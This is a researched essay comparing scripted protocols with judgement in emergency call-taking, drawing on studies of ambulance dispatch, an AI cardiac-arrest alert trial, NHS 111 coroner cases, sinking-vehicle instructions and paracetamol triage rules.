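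Staff using the Medical Index avoided under-triage partly by sending too much help, which they did in 38% of calls. They chose the right priority only slightly more than half the time, although they were experienced and worked in a quiet test centre with the protocol in front of them. This suggests that judging urgency over the phone is hard whatever guidance the call-taker has on screen.

### Does clinical training help?

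In one Swedish study, call-takers using the same guideline were less accurate when they brought in a nurse, although nurses ought to do better if judgement is what counts. Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues (2022), in *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, compared 23,723 calls that a call-taker handled alone with 1,302 in which the call-taker brought in a nurse, taking the ambulance crew's assessment as the right answer. The chosen priority matched that assessment in 50.7% of calls handled alone and 41.5% of calls with a nurse. Under-triage rose from 22.9% to 32.0% with a nurse, while over-triage was 26% in both groups.

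These results don't show that nurses make dispatch worse. Call-takers had no set criteria for asking a nurse to help, so they presumably asked when a call confused them. The two groups of patients also differed in urgency. Crews put 45% of the patients from unaided calls in the two most urgent levels, compared with 33% of those from calls with a nurse. The researchers also left out every call that ended without an ambulance, so the data exclude cases where a nurse correctly told a caller that the patient could wait and see their own doctor.

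Comparisons between countries don't show much benefit from clinical training either. In one study, all the Danish call-takers had a medical background and 53% of the Swedish ones didn't, but the two groups were about equally likely to recognise a cardiac arrest. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier systematic review that found no difference in accuracy by type of protocol or by the call-takers' education. These findings weaken the case for relying on call-takers' judgement because of their expertise. But cardiac arrest is the one emergency that every call-taker drills for, and a nurse's knowledge may help more when the call is about a vague pain or a new medicine.

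### How often call-takers follow the protocol

Researchers were slow to measure how closely call-takers follow protocols. In their review *Adherence to guidelines and protocols in the prehospital and emergency care setting*, Ebben, Vloet and colleagues (2013) found 35 studies of ambulance crews and emergency departments but none of call-takers.

The usual estimate that Norwegian operators use the guideline in about 75% of emergency calls comes from a questionnaire. In *Variations in contact patterns and dispatch guideline adherence*, Ellensen, Hunskaar and colleagues (2014) asked operators at all 19 Norwegian centres how often they followed steps such as starting at the top of a card and working down. The average of 272 replies corresponded to "often", defined as more than 75% of calls. When asked why they sometimes didn't open the printed guideline, 55% said they found the criteria in their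 software instead, 33% said they already knew it, and 20% said it took too long. More experienced operators reported using the guideline slightly less.

Call-takers can follow guidelines much less closely than they report. In an earlier Norwegian study of drug-related calls, 99% of operators said they used the guideline, but recordings showed that they had established the patient's level of consciousness, a basic check when an overdose is possible, in only 64% of calls.

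For their later study, Ellensen and colleagues listened to 299 recordings from seven centres. They scored each call on whether the nurse confirmed the location within a minute, confirmed consciousness within a minute, and covered the criteria on the card. The average was 80% of the maximum, which is a little generous because a nurse could skip one criterion and still get full marks. In 64% of calls, the nurse had covered every criterion above the one they chose, and in 25% the nurse had skipped two or more.

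The median time to send an ambulance was 2 minutes 17 seconds when the nurse had covered every criterion and 3 minutes 48 seconds when the nurse had skipped two or more. Working through the card may save time, though some operators said it took too long, but the same difference could appear even if skipping criteria had no effect on speed. A nurse who settles on a less urgent line of the card has more lines above it to skip, and less urgent calls take longer, with a median of 4 minutes 10 seconds against 2 minutes 1 second for acute ones.

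Kirby and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and concluded that poor compliance with protocols is one of the main reasons call-takers miss cardiac arrests. *Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation for traumatic patients with out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* reports figures that fit this conclusion. Among 3,966 arrests with a medical cause, call-takers checked both consciousness and breathing in 59% and recognised 42%. Among 560 arrests caused by injury, they checked both in 15% and recognised 6%. Call-takers may have missed the arrests because they didn't ask. Alternatively, a caller describing a car crash may draw attention to the blood and wreckage, so that the call-taker neither asks about breathing nor thinks of cardiac arrest.

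Finnish call-takers are a partial counterexample to the idea that keeping to a script improves accuracy. They followed the protocol on consciousness and breathing in only 52% of cardiac arrests, yet they recognised at least 70%, going by the range that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues give for centres using criteria-based dispatch. If a caller opens with "he's not breathing and he's gone blue", asking whether he is breathing makes the call-taker more compliant but gives them no new information.

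The best evidence that compliance itself helps comes from Denmark, where call-takers already had a criteria-based protocol but didn't use it much. After they were trained to use it strictly on every call, recognition rose from 82% to 93%. The campaign also included on-screen reminders, and there was no comparison group, so strict use may not explain the whole increase. Still, the improvement was large given the high starting point, and it didn't require a new script.

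### Eighteen deaths in Denmark

Compliance might matter most in the calls that go wrong. Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues (2014), in *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, looked for deaths that a different priority could have prevented. Over 18 months, call-takers in three Danish regions gave 94,488 callers less than the most urgent response. Of these patients, 192 died on the day of the call. The researchers excluded 40 for lack of information, and three anaesthesiologists with no connection to the dispatch centres reviewed the medical records and recordings for the remaining 152.

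The panel found no death that a different response would definitely have prevented. It judged 18 deaths potentially preventable, and in 13 of those the call-taker had not used the protocol or had used it incorrectly.

In one of the 13, a man found his 77-year-old mother on the floor. He told the call-taker that she might have broken her arm and said twice that she was having severe trouble breathing. The call-taker chose the criterion for a possible fracture and sent an ambulance at the second level of urgency. She was in cardiac arrest when it arrived. The panel concluded that the call-taker should have chosen a criterion for breathing difficulty and sent the most urgent response, with a doctor.

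In the other five cases, the call-taker had reacted reasonably to what the caller said. In one, a husband rang about his 62-year-old wife, who was struggling to breathe, though the nurse could hear her talking and yelling in the background. The nurse correctly chose the protocol's entry for breathing difficulty that was gradually getting worse, so better compliance wouldn't have helped the wife. She was turning blue by the time the crew arrived, and she then went into cardiac arrest.

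Call-takers failed to use the protocol properly in 13 of the 18 potentially preventable deaths, or 72%. The Norwegian figures allow a tentative comparison. If call-takers normally fail to use the protocol properly in 25% of calls, you would expect about four or five of the 18 deaths to involve that failure by coincidence. The odds of failure are 13 to 5 among the deaths and 25 to 75 among ordinary calls. Dividing the first by the second suggests that a potentially preventable death is nearly eight times as likely when the call-taker doesn't use the protocol properly. If you use the recordings instead, where nurses skipped at least one criterion in 36% of calls, the answer is between four and five times.

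Neither figure is good evidence. The panel knew that every patient had died, and Andersen and colleagues had asked its members to say what the call-taker should have done differently. A death is easier to call preventable when there is an obvious mistake on the recording. Misuse of the protocol therefore made a death more likely to be included in the 18, so it's circular to count how many of the 18 involved misuse.

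The audit's selection criteria cause a similar problem. The audit included only people who got a lower priority and then died, so it couldn't include cases where a call-taker misused the protocol and sent too much help, however common those mistakes were.

The Norwegian figures also measure something different from what the Danish panel assessed. The 25% comes from nurses' reports about themselves on a questionnaire, and the 36% counts a single skipped line as a failure. The Danish panel decided for itself what counted as incorrect use, and the nurses and paramedics it assessed used a different guideline.

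Above all, the Danish study has no comparison group. Andersen and colleagues don't report how often call-takers misused the protocol in the 134 deaths that the panel considered unavoidable, or among the 94,336 patients who survived the day. If call-takers misused it in 72% of those calls too, the apparent link between misuse and avoidable death would disappear. To find out, reviewers would have to judge a random sample of the survivors' recordings without knowing who lived.

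The audit puts a rough limit on the harm. If perfect use of the protocol would have saved all 13 patients, that is one life for about every 7,300 lower-priority callers. But the limit applies only to calls with usable records. Of the 314,134 calls that reached the three centres, 39% lacked either a valid patient number or a protocol code, and a call-taker who ignored the protocol completely might well have entered no code.

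### An AI that listens to the call

Copenhagen's emergency service tried a different way to catch cardiac arrests that call-takers miss. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) used a machine-learning model to estimate the chance of a cardiac arrest during each call. When the estimate passed a threshold, the call was randomly assigned either to show the call-taker an alert or not. This is the only randomised trial that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found on recognising cardiac arrest in real calls.

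The alerts made little difference. Call-takers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests when they saw an alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 when they didn't (90.5%), a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise the arrest either way.

Yet across all 169,049 calls that it processed, the model flagged 85.0% of the arrests, while call-takers recognised 77.5%. Its alerts also came about 20 seconds before call-takers recognised the arrest. But more than four in five alerts were false. Staff were free to ignore them, and it appears that they often did. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if call-takers had acted on every alert, they would have caught 54 more arrests over the 16 months, and the service would have sent 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens. That seems worthwhile, but it's harder for call-takers to see this at the end of a shift, when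 the last four alerts have all been wrong.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it was too small to show whether a gain of two or three points was real. It also included only arrests that the model had flagged. Call-takers recognised about 90% of those without help, which left little room for improvement.

The model could only advise, and its accuracy made little difference unless a person acted on its advice. An AI assistant that tells a user his father is in cardiac arrest is in much the same position, except that the user has no training and no other source of advice.

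### From recognition to survival

These comparisons mostly measure whether call-takers recognised an emergency or chose the right priority, and none shows that a script, or stricter use of one, saves lives. The Copenhagen trial did not include survival as an outcome, and no one in the Swedish and Israeli simulations was actually ill.

Much can go wrong after a call-taker recognises a cardiac arrest. In Copenhagen, call-takers recognised more than 90% of the arrests in the trial but began CPR instructions in only 63%. Call-takers in the same region alerted nearby volunteer first responders in 57% of the arrests that met the criteria for doing so, according to ScienceNews' *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*. The American Heart Association's performance goals, which Naganathan and Moy list, include starting compressions within three minutes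 of the start of the call. In Oslo and Richmond, compressions took about four minutes to start, even though call-takers there had excellent records of asking the right questions.

Some evidence suggests that recognition affects survival. In a Dutch study that Ellensen and colleagues cite, 14% of patients were alive after three months when the call-taker had recognised the cardiac arrest, compared with 5% when the call-taker had missed it. Call-takers missed arrests mainly because they did not ask whether and how the patient was breathing.

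Patients whose cardiac arrest is missed differ from those whose arrest is recognised, and some of the differences should favour the missed patients. Gasping makes an arrest harder to recognise, but patients who gasp are more likely to survive, while an arrest is easier to recognise when the caller describes the patient as dead, and those patients are less likely to survive. So the Dutch comparison may understate the benefit of recognising an arrest. Other differences favour the recognised patients. For instance, if the caller is in another building, the call-taker is more likely to miss the arrest, and the caller can't do compressions.

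If we take the Danish retraining and Dutch survival figures at face value, strict use of the protocol would save roughly one extra patient per 100 cardiac arrests. Call-takers would recognise 11 more arrests in every 100, and each of those patients' chance of survival would rise by nine percentage points. This estimate combines data from two countries, as the calculation about the Danish deaths did, and assumes that the newly recognised patients would benefit as much as the others. The true figure could easily be half or double that.

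## What rigid scripts cost, and how wording and length change results

Following a script closely helps only if the script is good. By 2012, the Los Angeles Fire Department suspected that MPDS, the script it had used since 1989, was slowing call-takers down. In an internal study, it reviewed 166 cardiac arrest calls from one month. Callers started chest compressions in 31% of them and took 4 minutes and 12 seconds on average to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAFD dispatchers waste time getting 911 callers to start CPR* (2012). Marc Eckstein, the department's medical director, wanted call-takers to start the process within 90 seconds.

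In one of these calls, the caller said the patient was taking short breaths and that nobody was sure his chest was rising. The call-taker asked five times whether the man was breathing, and at one point insisted that "either he's breathing or he's not". More than 75 seconds into the call, the caller asked whether paramedics were on their way. The call-taker replied that they would have to wait until the questions were finished. Under King County's rule, an answer of "not really sure" would have been enough to send paramedics.

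Clawson, who created MPDS, blamed the department's problems on call-takers who didn't follow his questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAFD launches overhaul of procedures for handling 911 calls* (2014). He had a point about this call, since the department's own study criticised the call-taker for hesitating. But the software required call-takers to enter an answer to each question before continuing, which encourages them to keep pressing callers for a yes or a no. They also had to sort patients into hundreds of categories, including more than 30 kinds of stroke. The department couldn't simply delete a question, and Eckstein compared asking the vendor for changes to asking for a special version of Microsoft Office.

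The city had a good reason for adopting the script. In December 1987, Ziporah Lam's family called three times before she died, and call-takers dismissed their complaints. Investigators concluded that the call-takers hadn't asked the proper questions. *Seminal Case* (Clawson, 2018) notes that they were certified ambulance technicians with plenty of street experience, but had received only a loosely structured orientation to call-taking.

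### A shorter script in Los Angeles

On 1 December 2014, the department replaced MPDS with a system it wrote itself, the Los Angeles Tiered Dispatch System. The new script has fewer opening questions, and call-takers skip any that the caller has already answered. They treat a vague reply about consciousness or breathing as a sign of agonal breathing. They also say early on that help is coming, so that callers are less likely to interrupt the questions to ask about it.

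*Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Sanko, Feng and colleagues, 2021) compares the first three months of 2014 with the same months of 2015. Reviewers from outside the department listened to 597 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests and judged whether each caller had limited English.

| | Fluent, old script | Fluent, new script | Limited English, old script | Limited English, new script |
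|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest recognised | 73% | 78% | 73% | 91% |
| Telephone CPR | 131 of 261 (50%) | 160 of 268 (60%) | 7 of 26 (27%) | 22 of 35 (63%) |
| Median seconds to recognition | 103.5 | 70 | 175 | 101.5 |
| Median seconds to sending help | 74 | 53.5 | 92 | 77.5 |
| Median seconds to first compression | 231 | 178.5 | 264 | 200 |

Call-takers recognised only slightly more cardiac arrests when callers were fluent, and that difference could be due to chance. The main gain was speed. Call-takers recognised arrests about half a minute sooner and compressions started nearly a minute sooner, though the typical caller still took about three minutes to begin.

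With the old script, callers with limited English were about half as likely as fluent callers to give telephone CPR. With the new one, they were about equally likely. Call-takers used the interpreter line about as often in both years, so a change in interpreter use doesn't explain the improvement. A long script may be harder to get through in a second language. But the old figure for this group is based on seven callers who gave compressions, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

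The paper gives two sets of percentages for telephone CPR. For callers with limited English, the rate rises from 28% to 69% in the text and from 27% to 63% in the table. The text's figures match 7 of 25 callers and 22 of 32, which also reproduce the odds ratio of 5.66 printed beside them. So the number of people who gave compressions appears to be the same in both sets, and the text leaves out four calls. Sanko and colleagues don't explain why. The text may exclude calls in which the call-taker never had a chance to ask about consciousness and breathing, since *Implementation of the Los Angeles Tiered Dispatch System* (2020), an earlier paper on the same 597 calls, reports some results separately for calls in which they had that chance. The earlier paper also gives an overall rise from 43% to 57%, which neither set of counts reproduces. All three versions show an overall gain of between 12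 and 15 percentage points.

Both systems were scripted, so the result is weak evidence on whether call-takers should use their judgement. Call-takers using the new script had more freedom to skip questions but less discretion on the most important point, because they no longer had to decide what a vague answer about breathing meant.

The same staff used both scripts and had far more practice with the old one, which makes the improvement more convincing. But they knew that the press and the city were watching the new system. Two of the researchers, Sanko and Eckstein, worked for the department, and Eckstein had overseen the change.

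### What the seconds could be worth

Survival didn't differ in the group with limited English, where 3 of 26 patients left hospital alive under the old script and 4 of 35 under the new one. With so few patients, even a large benefit could have gone unnoticed.

*How to Make the Most of Your Dispatch CPR Instructions* (Erich, 2016) cites a Swedish review of more than 30,000 cardiac arrests. After 30 days, 10.5% of patients were alive if someone had given CPR before the ambulance arrived, compared with 4.0% if nobody had. For a rough estimate of the effect of delay, suppose that CPR accounts for the whole difference of 6.5 percentage points. Suppose also that the crew arrives six and a half minutes into the call, and that the benefit of CPR falls steadily from 6.5 points if compressions start immediately to zero if they start when the crew arrives. Each minute of delay then lowers the patient's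 chance of surviving 30 days by one percentage point.

Based on the figures for fluent callers, about 50 of every 100 patients would receive compressions with either script. Starting 52.5 seconds sooner with the new script would save 0.44 lives among them. Another ten would receive compressions only with the new script, after about three minutes, which would save a further 0.35 lives. That makes about 0.8 extra survivors per 100 cardiac arrests. Los Angeles had roughly 300 eligible arrests per quarter, so the new script might save about ten people a year.

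The true number could easily be half that, because patients who receive bystander CPR probably have better chances for other reasons, such as having collapsed in front of someone. It could also be higher if the first minutes matter more than the later ones. Confirming a benefit this small would take many thousands of calls.

### Changing a few words

Los Angeles changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change helped most. Researchers in Perth, Western Australia, studied individual phrases in recorded calls about confirmed cardiac arrests.

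The MPDS prompt is "Okay, tell me exactly what happened", but some call-takers said "what's happened" instead. Riou et al. (2017), in *‘Tell me exactly what’s happened’*, analysed 188 calls and found that callers who heard "what's happened" had about four times the odds of answering with a brief report of the problem. The others tended to tell the story from the beginning. Reports took 9 seconds and stories took 18. Call-takers sent an ambulance after 50 seconds when they got a report and 58 when they got a story.

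The eight-second difference is between the two kinds of answer, so the change of wording must save less. If it led a third of callers to report what happened instead of telling a story, it would save an average of under three seconds a call. That saving is small, but it has no downside. A reviewer checking these calls against the script could also have marked the better wording as an error, which is a minor problem for people who equate compliance with quality.

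Wording seems to matter more when call-takers ask for CPR. *‘We're going to do CPR’* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) examined 424 calls in which the call-taker had recognised the arrest and the caller was with the patient. Callers agreed 97% of the time when call-takers said something like "we are going to do CPR", 84% when they said "we need to do CPR", and 43% when they asked "do you want to do CPR?" King County's wording, "Would you like to do CPR", is closest to the question that got 43% agreement.

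Some of the difference may come from the callers, because the phrases weren't assigned at random and a call-taker who hears reluctance may be more likely to ask than to tell. Still, a frightened person can easily hear "do you want to?" as permission to say no. Persistence also helped, as 25 of the 66 callers who first declined later agreed. An AI assistant that asks "Would you like me to explain CPR?" may invite refusal in the same way, although people could react differently to text.

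Callers often give answers like the son's "sort of breathing". Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018), in *‘She's sort of breathing’*, studied 176 calls in which call-takers asked whether the patient was breathing. Fifty callers gave a qualified yes, such as "yes but gasping", and call-takers missed the cardiac arrest in 32 of those cases. The researchers deliberately chose about as many missed arrests as recognised ones, so call-takers in general probably miss fewer arrests after such answers. But the qualification was a clue to agonal breathing, and call-takers often didn't follow it up.

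Scripts can also cause problems when callers describe the emergency before they are asked. Suppose a woman first says that her husband has collapsed, and the call-taker then asks for her address and phone number. When the call-taker later reads the scripted "tell me exactly what happened", she may think she is being asked for something new and leave out the collapse. In another analysis, Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018) found that this can cause delays and lose important information. Some call-takers avoided the problem by repeating what the caller had said and asking for confirmation.

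A service could respond to these findings by rewriting its script. That seems right for the request to start CPR, which is nearly the same on every call. If "we're going to do CPR" works best, the service can have every call-taker say it immediately, whereas call-takers who choose their own words will probably keep asking "do you want to?" A script seems less suitable for the opening, where the best thing to say depends on what the caller has already said.

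### NHS 111 and illnesses that don't fit the questions

NHS 111 is England's telephone service for urgent medical problems that may not need an ambulance. Most of its call-takers have no clinical qualifications. They use NHS Pathways, the software that many English ambulance services also use for 999 calls. Their questions begin with immediate threats to life and move on to less urgent symptoms. The system then recommends what care the patient needs and how soon, but doesn't attempt a diagnosis.

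In December 2014, Melissa Mead rang 111 about her twelve-month-old son William, who had a chest infection. According to The Independent, she was told that his condition was non-urgent and that someone would ring back within six hours. A doctor rang back after three hours. William died that night of sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs.

Pulse's *NHS 111 ‘not sensitive enough’ to pick up potentially fatal conditions* reported that NHS England's investigators criticised NHS 111's software for its limited sensitivity to warning signs of sepsis, including a sudden drop in temperature. According to BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'*, they thought a medically trained person would probably have recognised William's cries in the background as those of a child in distress, but the script did not account for what the adviser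 could hear. The government's statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2016) said that advisers had learned not to deviate from the script and needed training in when to ask more.

Peter Holden, a former GP negotiator, told Pulse that this is what happens when you "mechanise a triage system that requires judgement". But GPs using their own judgement had also seen William repeatedly without recognising how ill he was. The minister pointed out in the Lords that the adviser did refer the call to an out-of-hours GP, who spoke to William's mother and decided what to do. The script missed something important that evening, and so did this GP, who couldn't see William's earlier records. Those records might have led to a different decision.

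NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) changed both the rules and the room for judgement. It added a question about whether a young child was severely ill with cold hands or feet. If a baby under one was cool, cold or clammy with no other symptoms, advisers now had to recommend an emergency department within an hour or something more urgent. William, at twelve months, would have been just too old for the second rule. NHS England also told advisers to pass more complex calls to clinicians, and planned to check that callers found the recommendation reasonable.

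A decade later, coroners were still raising similar problems. *Oliver Shelley* (Henderson, 2026) describes a 999 call in July 2024 from the parents of 17-year-old Oliver. They reported vomiting, reduced consciousness and a rash that didn't fade under pressure, and said they feared meningitis. The call-taker couldn't decide which symptom to put first and asked a colleague whether there was a meningitis pathway, but there wasn't one. The parents were promised a call back within 20 minutes, but it came after an hour and 41 minutes. By then they had taken Oliver to hospital themselves, and he died that night.

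NHS England (2026) replied that it had built sepsis questions into many symptom pathways because callers may not recognise the illness. If the call-taker had chosen behaviour change, rash, vomiting or headache, the questions that followed would have led to an ambulance at category 2, the second most urgent level. The ambulance service accepted that the call-taker hadn't handled the call properly. NHS England's reply is a good defence of the questions inside the pathways, but a call-taker has to choose a pathway before reaching them, and this one didn't know that any of those four would have led to the right questions.

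Under NHS Pathways rules, advisers handling a confusing call should get help from a clinician if they can't identify the main symptom, or if the caller gives three "not sure" answers. An AI assistant could follow a similar rule if it had a clinician to pass the user to. In Oliver's case, the call-taker put him in the queue for a clinician, but nobody rang in time. NHS England leaves local services to manage such delays.

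Two scripts can also assign the same patient different priorities. Theo Tuikubulau was three when he died of sepsis in July 2022. His mother had said his lips had turned "a little blue" and he was fighting for every breath. Wiltshire (2026), in *Theo Tuikubulau*, found that her description led to a category 1 response, the most urgent, under MPDS, but only category 2 under NHS Pathways. Devon used MPDS for 999 calls and NHS Pathways for 111, so the priority depended on which number a parent rang.

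In March 2026, NHS England (2026) defended the difference in how the systems treat blue lips. It argued that sending the fastest response to every patient with any blueness could delay help for the sickest, and that both systems should put a child like Theo in category 1 because he was also drifting in and out of consciousness. The coroner asked how that fitted the evidence at the inquest. NHS England (2026) replied in June that call-takers should treat a child under five who is "in and out" as unconscious. It had asked both providers to run test calls, which gave category 1 if the call-taker recorded the child as not fully conscious. It also promised to remind services of the rule.

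No script can include everything that might matter. The London Ambulance Service suggested adding previous neurosurgery to the notes that help advisers choose a pathway. NHS England (2026) declined because the system is organised by symptoms and doesn't have a pathway for every operation or condition. Previous neurosurgery is like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a rare fact that should change a prediction but isn't in the formula. One more line would be easy to add, but a line for every past operation would make the notes too long to use.

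These cases come from coroners' reports, which are written after someone has died and so leave out the calls that went well. NHS Pathways supports more than 2.5 million assessments a month, so we can't estimate how often it fails from a few cases. They are more useful for identifying where it can fail, particularly when advisers choose a pathway and when they interpret an answer that is neither yes nor no.

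### How to leave a sinking car

Following a script can endanger callers when the script itself is wrong, as it once was for sinking cars. Call-takers used to ask callers where they were and tell them to stay calm until rescuers arrived. *The Evidence Base for a New “Vehicle in Water” Emergency Dispatch Protocol* (Giesbrecht, 2016) explains that this was dangerous because a car usually floats for only a minute or two before the water reaches the side windows, and the pressure then makes both doors and windows very hard to open. Ambulance crews in American cities take about six and a half minutes on average to reach a serious crash.

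In 2001, a caller in Florida drowned in a sinking car before help came, and the recording of the call led to demands for a change. The academy that maintains MPDS set up a committee in 2010 and approved a new protocol in 2013. Under that protocol, once the call-taker knows a car is sinking, the priority is to get everyone out.

Before helping anyone else, the caller undoes their own seatbelt and opens a rear side window, since electric windows may stop working within a minute. A rear window will stay above water longer because the engine pulls the front down. The caller then frees the children, oldest first, and pushes them out before leaving. An older child can hold on to the car outside, but an adult who frees a baby first has to hold it while trying to help the others. If no window opens, the caller looks for a hammer or a centre punch and strikes a side window near its front edge.

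Few people could work all this out in a minute, so the new instructions are a strong case for fixed steps. The order of the children is particularly easy to get wrong by instinct, but Giesbrecht grades the evidence for that step as low quality, compared with strong evidence for getting out immediately.

The new protocol also breaks the usual rule of getting the location first. In *Sinking Vehicle*, Thompson, writing for the academy, rejects the argument that a call-taker should spend even a little time on the address in case a police officer is nearby. The academy now has call-takers send help, give instructions and then return to the questions, according to the Journal of Emergency Dispatch's *Without Pause*. The academy made a similar exception for drivers with a stuck accelerator. The same journal's *Stop the Car* recounts a 2012 case in which a woman in a runaway car going about 115 miles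 an hour was too frightened to give her location intelligibly.

The older scripts weren't all as bad as this history suggests. Giesbrecht reports no progress in changing them in the ten years after the Florida death, but a protocol that News On 6 (2009) described already told callers in a floating car to lower the windows and get out as fast as possible. The academy's magazine dates the protocol's first version to 2001 in *Time Running Out* but to 2008 in *Get Out Fast*. Many centres may not have had the better instructions or may not have used them.

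Call-takers using their own judgement might not have saved more people. Many people also believed that they should stay in the car until it filled with water, so a call-taker without a script might well have given the same advice. A script can spread bad advice to every centre that uses it, but replacing the script can also correct the advice in all of them at once. The academy recorded 1,773 uses of its protocol for sinking and flooded vehicles between August 2019 and August 2022, according to *Hard Rain Traps Vehicle* in the Journal of Emergency Dispatch. Call-takers therefore need the protocol, though the count doesn't measure how many people got out.

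Giesbrecht advises people in a sinking car not to use their phones until they have escaped. Anyone who types to an AI assistant from a floating car has already used part of the minute they have to escape, so the assistant should tell them how to get out before it asks questions or explains how to reach 911.

### Sending too many people to hospital

After a death, people understandably want the script to identify the next similar case, but each new trigger also flags people who aren't seriously ill. If a new question wrongly sent patients to hospital in one of every thousand NHS Pathways assessments, that would add about 2,500 visits a month. NHS England uses the same reasoning about ambulances in its argument about blue lips.

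Pulse, a publication for health professionals, had previously reported that three-quarters of NHS 111's referrals to accident and emergency departments (A&E) were unnecessary, and that the same proportion of its referrals to GPs were inappropriate. GP leaders wanted to scrap the service at the time, and it is easier to judge whether a visit was necessary after a doctor has examined the patient. A parent told that a feverish baby is fine may also consider the trip worthwhile. Even so, if the figure is roughly right, the service was missing some dangerous illnesses while sending large numbers of people to hospital unnecessarily.

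Los Angeles reduced both kinds of error by changing its script. *Effect of new 9-1-1 system on efficiency of initial resource assignment* (Sanko, Lane and Eckstein, 2019) compared 563,188 incidents from nine-month periods before and after the change. Over-triage fell from 44% to 33%, which the study estimates saved more than 23,000 dispatches. Critical under-triage, which means sending a basic crew to a patient in the greatest medical need, fell from 0.20% to 0.12%.

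Those percentages overstate the second improvement because they are shares of the calls that got a basic crew, and the new system sent basic crews to many more people. As a share of all incidents, critical under-triage fell by about a quarter, from 7.1 to 5.3 per 10,000. This is still a good result, since sending fewer paramedics would normally lead to more missed emergencies.

NHS England has mainly responded by having clinicians take over or review more calls. The three-quarters figure limits how many hospital visits this could prevent. Suppose advisers send 100 people to A&E and 75 don't need to go. A clinician who spotted two-thirds of those 75 would prevent 50 unnecessary visits, but wrongly reassuring even one of the other 25 could be dangerous.

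It is hard to say how close real clinicians come to that. The Swedish comparison of calls with and without a nurse doesn't settle this because it left out the calls where a nurse would save the most trips. William Mead's case shows that a clinician can misjudge a case even after speaking to the family, and Oliver Shelley's case shows that the review can come too late. Oliver's ambulance service has since introduced a system that moves higher-risk patients up the queue for a clinician.

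Review can also lead to a faster response. NHS England says that the extra clinicians in its 999 centres reassess patients who didn't initially get a category 1 response, including very young children and people with severe breathing difficulty. The clinicians can then send a faster ambulance, which may save some of these patients but won't reduce over-triage.

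## What poison centres show about fixed rules and expert advice

Much like NHS 111, poison centres have to identify the few callers in serious danger among the many who are in none. But a poison specialist can often do this by calculating the dose for the person's body weight, which determines how dangerous many substances are. The 53 American centres handled about 2.1 million human exposures in 2024, according to America's Poison Centers (2026), the body that accredits them.

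### Working out a dose

To choose between hospital and home care and decide whether to ring back, a specialist needs to know what the person took, how much, when, and whether they meant to harm themselves. The specialist also asks about age, weight and symptoms.

Paracetamol (acetaminophen) has one of the clearest rules. A small child who accidentally takes 200 milligrams or more per kilogram of body weight should go to hospital. *Acetaminophen Poisoning* (Dart, Erdman and colleagues, 2006) gave this threshold in its guidance for American poison centres. *Out-of-hospital assessment and triage of paracetamol (acetaminophen) exposure in the United States* (Fox, Dalton and colleagues, 2025) kept it when updating the guidance and extending it to Canada.

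Suppose a father finds his two-year-old daughter with an open bottle of 500 mg tablets. She weighs 12 kg, so her limit, at 200 mg per kilogram, is 2,400 mg. The bottle held 24 tablets, 18 are left, and he thinks his wife has taken two. The girl could have swallowed four, or 2,000 mg, and if she seems well, she can stay at home. But if his wife took only one, the girl may have had five, or 2,500 mg, and she should go to hospital.

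The rule is exact, but applying it here depends on what a frightened man remembers about his wife's headache. A sensible specialist would ask him to ring her. The child's weight matters too, because four tablets would put a 10 kg child exactly at the limit. Under the 2006 guideline, a child under six should go to hospital if nobody can work out the amount.

The specialist also has to ask whether the girl had paracetamol earlier in the week, because the 2025 limit for doses repeated over more than 48 hours is 100 mg per kilogram a day. For this girl that is 1,200 mg a day, half of what she could safely have had in a single day.

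If she does need to go to hospital, her parents have some time. Doctors can measure the drug in her blood from four hours after she swallowed it, and the antidote, acetylcysteine, usually works if they start it within eight to ten hours. Her father can therefore spend two minutes counting tablets, while the son whose father has collapsed has to spend that time on compressions.

### Which parts are rules

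The dose limit for home care and the instruction about self-harm are both rules. Dart and colleagues advise that anyone who has or may have taken paracetamol deliberately should go to hospital immediately, whatever the amount. They say anyone with signs of poisoning, such as repeated vomiting or confusion, should also go.

Specialists still have to judge whether the rule applies. They decide whether the caller's account is believable, whether a teenager took the tablets by accident as reported, and whether a child is vomiting because of the tablets or a stomach bug. Fox and colleagues base the decision on the dose only once the specialist considers the history accurate. The 2006 guideline covers paracetamol taken alone, and its panel wrote that it "does not substitute for clinical judgment".

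The limit also came from judgement. Most studies suggested that small children could stay at home below 200 mg per kilogram, but Dart and colleagues thought those studies were probably too small to detect rare cases of harm. Other reports described actual or possible toxicity in young children after single doses of 146 to 190 mg per kilogram. But national poison-centre data for 1990 to 2003 listed only 14 deaths linked to paracetamol in children under six. Only one involved a single acute exposure, and that child had also swallowed iron and an antihistamine. Nearly 39,000 young children were exposed in 2003, so a much lower limit would have sent many healthy toddlers for blood tests.

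Before the 2006 guideline, centres used different limits for sending patients to hospital, ranging from 120 to 201 mg per kilogram in a survey of their managers. The girl who swallowed four tablets would have gone to hospital under a limit of 150 and stayed at home under a limit of 200, so her treatment could have depended on which state she lived in. Fixed rules give consistent advice across centres only if the centres all use the same limit.

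American toxicologists published 17 national guidelines between 2003 and 2008, covering 107 ingredients. Most substances had no national guideline, so specialists relied on their own centre's guidelines, if it had any, or assessed the danger again each time someone called.

### How accurate the specialists are

During the first call, specialists at one regional centre predicted how severe each poisoning would be, and researchers compared their predictions with the outcomes of 22,576 cases. Given a random pair of a more severe and a less severe case, the specialists would have rated the more severe one higher about 94% of the time.

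The specialists were less good at spotting the worst cases, identifying only 62% of the patients who went on to have major effects. The figure was 68% when moderate effects and deaths were included. Serious poisonings are uncommon, so a specialist gets much less practice at recognising them than at reassuring parents whose child has swallowed toothpaste.

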